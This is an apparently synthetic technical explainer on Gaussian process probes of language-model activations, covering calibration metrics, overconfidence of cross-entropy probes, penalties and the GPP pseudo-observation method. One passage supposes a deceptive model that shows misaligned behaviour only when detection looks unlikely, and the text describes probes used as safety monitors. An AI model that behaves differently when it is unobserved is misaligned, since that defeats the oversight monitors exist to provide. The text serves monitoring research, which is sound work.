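# Gaussian process classifiers as probes of model activations: learning from few labels and stating calibrated confidence

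## Probes, probabilities and Gaussian processes

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, either to find out whether the network represents some property of its inputs or to watch for that property while the network runs. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it converts a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability. A Gaussian process probe starts from a probability distribution over many possible classifiers and uses the labelled examples to narrow it down. It outputs a probability and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, presented the method as a Bayesian extension of linear probing and reported that it works with very few labelled examples and measures its own uncertainty accurately. Judging those two claims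 requires some concepts from other fields, chiefly calibration, which began in weather forecasting, and the Gaussian process, which comes from statistics.

### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer is called the activation. A language model computes one such vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, each vector has 8,192 entries. In probing, a concept is a yes-or-no property of inputs, such as "this statement is true".

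Training a probe for a concept requires labelled activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) collected them for the concept "this interaction is high-stakes", meaning that it could have serious real-world consequences. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o for a wide range of situations, and then for messages that might arise in each. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating on the same scale. The researchers discarded messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or a confidence below 8. They ran the rest through Llama-3.3-70B and recorded the activations at layer 31. The probe is then trained on the resulting pairs of activations and labels, without further use of the language model.

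A message has many tokens, each with its own vector, and the builder of a probe has to reduce these vectors to a single score. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) average the vectors over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues tried six methods of doing this and found that plain and weighted averages did best, while using only the last token did consistently badly.

Given one activation a per input, the linear probe is

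p = σ(w·a + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of a, b is a single number called the bias, and σ is the logistic curve, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to a probability of 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

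Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy over N labelled examples, with label y equal to 1 or 0:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ].

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes of this kind for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in the network. The comparison fits because training the probe leaves the network unchanged. They also noted that the training problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

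Such probes add little computation, because the network computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

### Why labels run short

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 parameters, and there may be only a handful of labels to fit them. Labels are scarcest when the behaviour of interest is rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) consider a monitor for misaligned behaviour whose developers would have thousands of examples of good behaviour but perhaps only one to three verified examples of misaligned behaviour. Such examples may be rare because training has suppressed the behaviour almost everywhere, or because a deceptive model shows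 it only when detection looks unlikely.

They imitated this situation with spam emails and dishonest answers, using as few as 1 to 10 positive examples. They set no examples aside for choosing the probe's settings, because a real monitor would have no positives to spare. Training on all the available negatives (1,750 emails, 340 answers) worked better on average than training on only as many negatives as positives. Most of that advantage disappeared with 50 or more positives.

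The common remedy is to have a language model write the missing examples, but the number needed depends heavily on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for replies that could harm a person, but 164 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The difference comes mostly from how varied the inputs are under each concept. For any single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind were enough under all three concepts. But a reply can fail to follow an instruction in several different ways, and examples of one failure do little to help a probe detect the others. A claim that a probe "needs few labels" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many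 kinds of input the concept covers.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Anyone who acts on a probe's output has a use for the probability as well as the yes or no. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the relevant idea to weather forecasts: of all the days with an 80% forecast of rain, about 80% should turn out wet. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that it outputs,

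P(y = 1 | p = s) = s.

Calibration can only be checked over a long run of forecasts. If a classifier is calibrated, a user can calculate the threshold for acting on its forecasts. For example, if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to act when p exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the classifier is badly calibrated, the user has to search for the best threshold using more labelled data.

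Suppose two probes score the same ten inputs, four positive and six negative:

| Number of inputs | True label | Probe A gives | Probe B gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | positive | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | positive | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | negative | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 4 | negative | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by predicted probability and plots the observed frequency of positives in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Probe A has two points. It assigned 0.20 to five inputs, one of which is positive, so the observed frequency is also 0.20 and the point lies on the diagonal. It assigned 0.90 to five others, three of which are positive, so the observed frequency is 0.60 and the point lies well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

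The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs. For A it is 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.20| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.15.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For A, it is (3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.245. Log loss is again the cross-entropy, but computed on inputs that the probe did not train on. For A, it is 0.74. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

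AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The ten inputs form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Probe A orders 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong, for an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. Probe B scores every positive above every negative, so its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated. The inputs at 0.60 are all positive and those at 0.55 are all negative, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.49, and a user who acted on anything above 0.5 would flag all ten. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so one can fit an increasing curve that maps B's scores to better probabilities without changing its AUROC. Fitting that curve requires held-out labels, though, and a builder with only a handful of positives has none to spare.

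A probe that gave 0.40 to every input would have an ECE of zero here and a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than A's, yet it could not tell positives from negatives. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 0.55 and 0.60 fall into the same bin, B's average prediction is 0.57 against an observed frequency of 0.40, and its ECE drops from 0.49 to 0.17 with no change in the probe. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a bin can conceal opposite errors, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) adds that ECE is a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins. Proper scoring rules avoid the problems with bins, but, as *Calibrate* (2022) points out, they measure more than calibration, so one number is rarely enough to compare two probes. Probes A and B, for example, have almost identical Brier scores (0.245 and 0.246), although A's main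 fault is poor ranking and B's only fault is poor calibration.

In practice, estimates that rank cases equally well can differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model trained to forecast events. It compared the probability that the model wrote in its answer with the output of a probe on its activations, as estimates of whether the forecast would prove correct. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 for the written probabilities and 0.758 for the probe, but their ECEs were 0.093 and 0.044. Forecasts with a written probability of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. Probes can also be poorly calibrated. Those of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets, but their probabilities were mostly too low when measured against GPT-4o's labels. To choose uncertain cases to pass to a larger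 model, the team picked the scores nearest the median, because a score of 0.5 did not correspond to the greatest uncertainty.

### Fuzziness and ignorance

Even a well-calibrated probability of 0.6 does not show whether the uncertainty comes from a blurred category or from too few examples. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an olive. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit (72% say so of an avocado and 40% of an acorn). They know what olives and fruit are, but the category has a blurred edge. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told that it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket. In this case the person is unsure because one example cannot settle whether "blicket" means olives in general or something that belongs in cocktails.

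The first case is aleatory uncertainty, where the label itself varies for inputs of this kind. More labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not move it towards 0 or 1. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few relevant labels, and a few more blickets would reduce it quickly. Collecting labels is worth the expense only in the second case, but a linear probe outputs 0.6 in both.

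Wang and colleagues ran their method on both olive questions. For "fruit" it gave a probability of 57% and a score of 2.3 on their measure of the probe's knowledge. For "blicket" the knowledge score was only 0.49, so the method did separate the two cases. But the blicket probability was 91%, which is far from the 60% in the thought experiment and hard to reconcile with the paper's view that a probe with little knowledge should avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. A user who saw only the probabilities would have thought the blicket answer was more certain.

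### Gaussian processes

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a probe has to keep track of all the classifiers that remain plausible given the labels, and a Gaussian process (GP) is a convenient way to do this. A GP is a probability distribution over functions such that, for any finite set of points a₁, …, aₙ, the values f(a₁), …, f(aₙ) are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, often zero, and a kernel k(a, a′) specify the GP completely. The kernel gives the covariance between f(a) and f(a′). A large covariance means that we assume, before seeing any labels, that the function takes similar values at the two points.

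Regression, where one observes the function's values directly, shows how learning works. Take a zero mean and a single training point a₁, with an observation y₁ = f(a₁) + noise, where the noise has variance τ². For any other point a, the pair f(a) and y₁ is jointly Gaussian, and the standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another gives the posterior:

mean: m(a) = y₁ × k(a, a₁) / (k(a₁, a₁) + τ²)

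variance: v(a) = k(a, a) − k(a, a₁)² / (k(a₁, a₁) + τ²)

Suppose k(a, a) is 1 everywhere, τ² is 0.25 and y₁ is 2. At a₁, the posterior mean is 1.6 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. At a point whose covariance with a₁ is 0.8, the mean is 1.28 and the variance is 0.49. Where the covariance is zero, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, as before the observation. With more training points, the formulas keep their form, except that a matrix of kernel values replaces k(a₁, a₁) and a matrix inverse replaces the division. The variance does not depend on the observed value y₁, only on where the training points lie and how noisy they are.

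The approach is attractive for detecting ignorance because it returns to the prior far from the data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the desired behaviour with a model trained on a sine wave between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's predictions go wrong and its predicted standard deviation grows, which signals the errors.

Labels are either 0 or 1, unlike the values in regression, so a GP classifier treats f as a latent (unobserved) function and passes it through the logistic curve to get a probability, g(a) = σ(f(a)). Each function drawn from the GP becomes a classifier, which gives a distribution over classifiers. The average of g(a) over the posterior is the judged probability, the number to compare with a linear probe's output. The exact formulas above no longer apply, because a label of 1 is not a noisy reading of f, so practical methods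 use approximations. GPP replaces each label with artificial noisy readings of latent functions.

The spread of g(a) around its average provides the information needed in the olive example. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two training points that lie close together and have opposite labels. For a query near them, the plausible classifiers all give values close to 0.5, because the evidence suggests a fuzzy label. For a query far away, some give nearly 0 and others nearly 1, and their average is also 0.5.

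Textbooks often describe GPs as non-parametric, which means that the number of parameters is not fixed in advance and can grow with the data. A linear probe on 8,192 entries is parametric because it has 8,193 parameters however many labels it trains on, and its builder can discard the training set after fitting them. The GP formulas use every training point through the kernel, so each new example can add detail to the function. The kernel determines how much detail, and some kernels allow no more than a fixed set of weights would.

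## Why cross-entropy probes become overconfident when labels are few

With few labels and high-dimensional activations, a linear probe can classify every training example correctly whatever the labels are. Once it does, scaling up its weights always lowers the cross-entropy. Larger weights push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the probe becomes more confident the longer it trains, although the evidence stays the same.

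### A few points are always separable

A labelled set is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. Activations in the open model Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. If 20 labelled activations are linearly independent, then the 20 equations in 4,096 unknowns, w·a = 1 for each positive a and w·a = −1 for each negative a, have a solution w that separates the set. This is true for any labels, even random ones. Linear independence rules out exact duplicates with different labels, which no hyperplane can separate.

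Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 covers larger sets. Suppose N points in d dimensions are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the 2^N possible labellings, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [ C(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the enlarged set, and to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). Applying this step repeatedly gives the formula.

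A bias acts as one more dimension, so a linear probe on d entries can separate C(N, d+1) labellings of N points. In the plane, it can separate all 8 labellings of three points that are not on a line, and 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's corners. The other two give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the opposite label. In general, every labelling of up to d + 1 points is separable. Cover (1964) showed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that half of all labellings are still separable when there are two points per weight. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 weights, so it could fit any labelling of 8,193 examples and half of the labellings of 16,386.

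Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if two hyperplanes both fit the training labels but give the point different labels. When N is no larger than d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With twenty labels, practically every new activation is therefore ambiguous, and the probe's output depends on which of the perfect fits training reaches.

### Confidence that grows with training time

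Suppose a probe gives a positive training example a score w·a + b of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary unchanged but raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98, and cuts the loss to 0.018. Doubling them again gives a probability of 0.9997 and a loss of 0.0003. If every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, each doubling lowers every term of the loss. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio noted, but when the data are separable, no finite weights minimize the loss.

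Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of w therefore slowly converges, while its length grows without limit. The theorem holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough, and a bias can be included by adding an input entry fixed at 1. In the paper's example, the optimiser Adam also reached zero training error, but with w pointing in a different direction.

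If we ignore the remainder, a new input that scores 0.5 under ŵ, half as much as the nearest training examples, has a score of 0.5 ln t after t steps. The probe therefore gives it odds of √t to 1. With the same 20 labels, its probability rises from 0.91 after 100 steps to 0.99 after 10,000.

How quickly this happens depends on how the activations are spread. If they were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, a typical new input would have a score only about √(20/4,096), or 7%, as large as those of the training examples. Its probability would move away from 0.5 much more slowly, but it would still drift towards 0 or 1 without any new evidence.

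The drift does not have to hurt accuracy. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional image classifier without any penalty on its weights. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The classifier made fewer mistakes but was more confident in those that remained. For linear classifiers, they proved that the validation loss must eventually grow with ln t if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example. They recommend using the validation error instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. This is sensible for someone who needs only the yes-or-no answer, but it would give worse probabilities to a user who needs them.

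### More labels than entries

Having more labels than activation entries does not guarantee a finite best fit, which exists only if the classes overlap, so that every hyperplane misclassifies something. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives how much data this takes when the inputs are Gaussian and both N and d are large. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the inputs, a finite fit needs more than two examples per entry, in agreement with Cover. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, it needs about 3.9 per entry (d/N below 0.255), or about 16,000 examples for 4,096 entries. The requirement also rises as the labels become more strongly related to the inputs, so a concept that the activations represent very clearly needs more labels. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to inputs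 with elliptical distributions and to other models of yes-or-no outcomes.

Even when a finite fit exists, it is too confident. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features, which is five examples per feature and enough by one common rule of thumb. The fitted weights were still about 1.5 times too large on average, which turns a true score of 2 (a probability of 0.88) into about 3 (0.95), with a lot of random scatter as well. With ten examples per feature, the factor was 1.17. Their theory predicts both numbers. It assumes independent Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model, but a simulation with features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2 showed the same inflation.

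Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, turned this into a theorem about calibration. They also assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a true logistic model, with N and d growing at a fixed, small ratio d/N. Under these conditions, for every output p above 0.5, the actual frequency of positives is lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/N. For every p below 0.5, the actual frequency is higher than p, again by an amount roughly proportional to d/N.

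The proof separates two causes. One is the inflated length of w, and the other is error in its direction. Write w* for the true weights, θ for the angle between w and w*, and Z for a standard Gaussian variable. When the probe outputs p, the actual frequency of positives is

E[ σ( (‖w*‖/‖w‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z ) ].

Suppose both vectors have length 1 and cos θ is 0.8. An output of 0.90 then corresponds to an actual frequency of about 0.84, even though w has the right length. If w is also 1.5 times too long, the frequency drops to 0.75. Shrinking w can compensate for both errors on average, but it cannot correct the direction.

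Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence when their assumptions did not hold. They fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs from five classes, with 3,072 features each, and it was overconfident both on the true labels and on artificial ones drawn from a logistic model. But not all classifiers are overconfident. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for the logistic curve that produced slight underconfidence in their simulation, though only at confidences between 0.50 and 0.51.

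These results describe probes with thousands of labels. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the corrections from Sur and Candès do not apply where no finite fit exists. A probe with 20 labels and 4,096 entries has no finite fit, so its weights cannot be corrected by dividing them by Sur and Candès's inflation factor.

### Penalising large weights

The standard remedy is to add an L2 penalty to the loss and minimise

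L + (λ/2) ‖w‖².

The weights now stay finite, because the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, and the loss cannot fall below zero to offset it. At w = 0 and b = 0 the sum of loss and penalty is ln 2, so the best fit has ‖w‖² of at most 2 ln 2 / λ.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose we give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance v₀. The log posterior density is then −N·L − ‖w‖²/(2v₀), plus a constant. Maximising it is the same as minimising the penalised loss with λ = 1/(N v₀). A penalised linear probe is therefore the single most probable classifier given the labels and this prior. For a fixed prior, λ shrinks as labels accumulate, so confidence again depends on the amount of evidence.

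A toy case shows the effect. Let the activation have one entry, equal to 1 for every positive and −1 for every negative, with equal numbers of each and no bias:

| Labels | Prior standard deviation of w | Fitted w | Probability at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.83 | 0.997 |
| 2 or 20 | no penalty | grows without limit | tends to 1 |

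With only two labels, the probability is 0.66 or 0.98 depending on the prior, so the choice of λ matters. Researchers usually choose it by trying several values on held-out data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained L2-penalised probes on 113 datasets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. They tried ten settings for each type of probe and kept the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. This gives a strong baseline for ranking, but it may not give good probabilities. In the toy case, every fit in the table has an AUROC of 1, so AUROC can't be used to choose between them.

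The conflict also appears in less artificial settings. Bai and colleagues remark that an L2 penalty will generally reduce the calibration error, but that the best penalty strength may differ for accuracy and calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for penalised logistic regression in high dimensions. It splits the expected loss into a calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the outputs would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. The two errors reach their minimum at different penalty strengths λ. Choosing λ by validation loss, which is the sum of the two, therefore gives a compromise that minimises neither.

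### Temperature and Platt scaling

Berta and colleagues suggest minimising refinement error during training and correcting the calibration afterwards. Temperature scaling, a common way to make this correction, replaces the probability σ(z) with σ(βz), where z is the probe's score. One chooses β to minimise the cross-entropy on a reserved calibration set. A β below 1 makes the probe less confident without changing its yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5 or its AUROC. Platt scaling uses σ(βz + c), where the added parameter c can also correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

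Fitting one or two parameters takes far fewer labels than fitting 4,097 weights, but those labels cannot come from the training set. On separable training data, every example is already on its correct side, so cross-entropy keeps falling as β grows and the best β is infinite. The same happens on a small calibration set if the probe gets every example right, as a good probe may well do with five examples. Recalibration then makes the probe more confident without limit. Platt's original method guarded against overconfidence by smoothing the labels, as Bai and colleagues note. This smoothing is another way of bringing in prior information.

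Temperature scaling also applies the same β to every input, so two inputs with equal scores get the same probability even if one is much like the training examples and the other is unlike any of them.

### Averaging over classifiers

The Bayesian alternative is the judged probability, averaged over the posterior. For a given activation, let the score f have a roughly Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance s². The average is then

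E[σ(f)] ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

The derivation replaces the logistic curve with Φ(f√(π/8)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The Gaussian average of Φ(f√(π/8)) is exactly Φ(μ√(π/8) / √(1 + πs²/8)), and switching back to the logistic curve gives the result.

If μ is 3, the average probability is 0.95 when s² is 0 and 0.80 when s² is 9. A variance of 9 can arise when each weight has a prior variance of 1 and a new activation has two parts. The first part lies in the directions that the training activations span and contributes a score of 3. The second has length 3 and is perpendicular to all the training activations. The penalised fit has zero weight in the perpendicular directions, because any weight there would raise the penalty without lowering the loss. The second part therefore does not affect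 its score, and it outputs 0.95. The labels provide no information about the weights in those directions, so the posterior keeps the full prior variance there, which contributes 3² × 1 = 9 to s². Even if the score from the first part were known exactly, the average probability would be 0.80. With a perpendicular part of length 10, it would be 0.62.

Averaging works like a temperature that varies from input to input and needs no calibration set. Since the denominator is always positive, the average falls on the same side of 0.5 as σ(μ), but the ranking of inputs can change. For example, an input with μ = 3 and s² = 9 gets a lower average than one with μ = 2 and no variance, whose average is 0.88.

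Averaging may change predictions little for inputs that resemble the training data. In the toy case with two labels, the penalised fit gives 0.66 at a = 1 under the narrower prior, and the exact posterior average is 0.65. Under the wider prior, the values are 0.98 and 0.96. The choice of prior therefore changes the prediction much more than averaging does in this case.

The average also depends on its assumptions. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) compared the average with L2-penalised logistic regression when the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, assuming Gaussian inputs and labels generated with Φ in place of the logistic curve. They proved that the average is calibrated in this setting and computed it with a formula of the same form as the one above, dividing the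 mean score by a term that grows with the posterior variance. But their method uses the true prior and noise level, which nobody knows for a real concept in a language model. They also found that a suitable penalty can reduce the overconfidence of logistic regression.

A GP probe should therefore be compared with a linear probe whose penalty has been tuned with the same labels, preferably for log loss or Brier score if the claim is about probabilities. Beating an unpenalised probe could show only that a prior helps, and a penalty gives the linear probe one too. Any advantage over the penalised probe from averaging should appear mainly on inputs with a large s². Wang and colleagues claim a further benefit on these inputs, since they use the epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs, a kind that the labelled examples did not cover.

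## How a Gaussian process probe is computed

Averaging over classifiers requires the posterior mean and variance of the latent function at each activation, and a GP classifier has no exact formula for these. GPP instead applies the regression formulas to its artificial readings. This makes the probe easy to compute, but its outputs can differ greatly from those of an ordinary GP classifier with the same prior.

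### Why there is no exact posterior

Let f₁, …, f_N be the latent values at N labelled activations and K the matrix of kernel values between them. If we code the labels yᵢ as +1 and −1 for the moment, the posterior density is

p(f | labels) = N(f; 0, K) × σ(y₁f₁) × … × σ(y_N f_N) / Z,

where N(f; 0, K) is the Gaussian prior and Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. In regression, each label would contribute a Gaussian factor, and a product of Gaussians is again Gaussian. The logistic factor has a different shape. A positive label makes strongly negative values of f implausible but hardly distinguishes 5 from 10, so it cuts away one side of the prior and leaves a lopsided posterior. Z is an N-dimensional integral with no closed form, and the posterior mean and variance have none either.

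With a single label, the integral is one-dimensional and a computer can evaluate it directly. Suppose the prior variance of f is 4.80, as GPP's usual settings imply. After one positive label, the latent value at that activation has a posterior mean of 1.37 and a variance of 2.91, and the judged probability there rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

### The standard approximations

The posterior has only one peak, because the logarithm of the logistic curve is concave, so it is reasonable to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), covers two ways to choose that Gaussian, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) compares these and several variational methods on six datasets with 100 to 767 training examples.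 Its reference is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws random samples from the posterior and approaches the right answer if it runs long enough.

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior by Newton's method and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. In the one-label example, the peak is at 1.15, below the true mean of 1.37, and the resulting probability is 0.69 instead of 0.71. The error grows with the number of dimensions and with the prior variance, since the peak of a lopsided distribution can lie far from its mean. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that the method's probabilities are strongly underconfident in such cases.

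Expectation propagation replaces every logistic factor with a Gaussian one, then improves the Gaussian factors one at a time. At each step it restores one true logistic factor, computes the mean and variance of the latent value at that example, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. It repeats these steps until the factors stop changing. Convergence isn't guaranteed in general, but Nickisch and Rasmussen always observed it for this kind of classifier. In their experiments, the means and variances from expectation propagation agreed almost perfectly with those from MCMC. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) had also found the method "surprisingly accurate" in an earlier comparison, *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*.

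Variational methods look for the Gaussian that differs least from the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The computable form of this divergence heavily penalises a Gaussian that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so the best Gaussian is too narrow and its predictions are slightly overconfident. A faster variant puts a separate lower bound on each logistic factor, which makes the overconfidence worse.

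| Method | Relative running time | Probabilities when the posterior is far from Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | strongly underconfident |
| Variational, separate bounds | 8 | strongly overconfident |
| Expectation propagation | 10 | close to MCMC |
| Variational, full divergence | 150 | slightly overconfident |
| MCMC | over 500 | reference |

The running times are averages over the datasets and depend partly on the implementation. All the Gaussian methods had similar error rates, because they nearly always got the sign of the latent mean right. The choice of approximation therefore matters mainly when the probe is used for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

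### From a Beta prior to two Gaussian processes

A cruder shortcut is to treat the labels 0 and 1 as noisy readings of a function and apply GP regression to them. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* and got poorly calibrated probabilities until they added Platt scaling, which required setting aside 20% of the training data. They proposed transforming the labels first, so that treating them as readings with Gaussian noise is a more reasonable approximation. GPP is the two-class version of their method, adapted to probing.

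Consider a single activation a and the unknown probability g(a) that its label is positive. GPP starts from the prior

g(a) ~ Beta(ε, ε).

The Beta distribution is a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. With ε = 1 it is uniform. With ε above 1 its density peaks at 0.5, and with ε below 1 its density is highest near 0 and 1, which suits a concept with few borderline cases. If labels at a were the only information, each positive label would add 1 to the first parameter and each negative label would add 1 to the second. But this would give the probe no information about any other activation, so the method has to express the Beta distribution in terms of functions that a GP can model.

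A Beta variable is a ratio of two independent Gamma variables, which take only positive values:

g(a) = t_α / (t_α + t_β), with t_α and t_β both drawn from Gamma(ε, 1).

Write f_α = ln t_α and f_β = ln t_β. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by t_α gives

g(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_α − f_β))) = σ(f_α − f_β).

The classifier's latent function is therefore f = f_α − f_β. If f_α and f_β were Gaussian, each could be the value of a GP at the activation a.

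The logarithm of a Gamma variable isn't Gaussian, so Milios and colleagues replace the Gamma variable with a log-normal one, whose logarithm is Gaussian by definition. They choose the log-normal variable that has the same mean and variance. A Gamma(α, 1) variable has mean α and variance α. If the logarithm of a log-normal variable has mean m and variance u, the variable itself has mean e^(m + u/2) and variance (e^u − 1) times the square of that mean. Setting the means equal and the variances equal gives (e^u − 1)α² = α, so

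u = ln(1/α + 1) and m = ln α − u/2.

The prior has α = ε, so both latent functions have variance v = ln(1/ε + 1) and mean μ = ln ε − v/2 at every activation. With ε = 0.1, v = 2.40 and μ = −3.50. The means cancel in f = f_α − f_β and the variances add, so f has prior mean 0 and variance 4.80.

Milios and colleagues remark that the log-normal approximation is imperfect when α is small, and at ε = 0.1 it is poor. The logarithm of a Gamma(0.1, 1) variable has mean −10.4 and variance 101, but the approximation gives −3.50 and 2.40. Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts 64% of its probability below 0.01 or above 0.99, while the approximation puts less than 4% there. With ε = 1 the Beta prior is uniform, but the approximation peaks at 0.5. Wang and colleagues plot the two densities together and suggest using a different value ε̂ in the formulas if it gives a better match, but matching the 64% would require an ε̂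 of about 10⁻²¹. It is safer to think of the prior in terms of its latent variance, 4.80, than the Beta distribution it is named after.

### Turning labels into readings

In GPP a positive label at aᵢ is supposed to change the distribution of g(aᵢ) from Beta(ε, ε) to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label to Beta(ε, ε + s). The strength s is at least 1 and sets how many ordinary labels each label counts for. The same log-normal formulas convert the new parameters into artificial readings of the latent functions, known as pseudo-observations. With

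v₊ = ln(1/(ε + s) + 1) and y₊ = ln(ε + s) − v₊/2,

a positive label at aᵢ becomes two readings:

- f_α(aᵢ) reads y₊, with noise variance v₊
- f_β(aᵢ) reads μ, with noise variance v.

A negative label swaps the roles of the two functions. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the settings Wang and colleagues use in their probing experiments, y₊ is 1.54 and v₊ is 0.18. A positive label thus gives a precise reading of f_α, which raises it from −3.50 toward 1.54. The reading of f_β is very noisy and equals its prior mean, so it leaves the mean unchanged and only reduces the variance.

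The method needs two GPs because the two readings have different noise. An ordinary two-class GP classifier needs only one function because the function for the negative class would be its mirror image. Here, the same label affects f_α and f_β differently.

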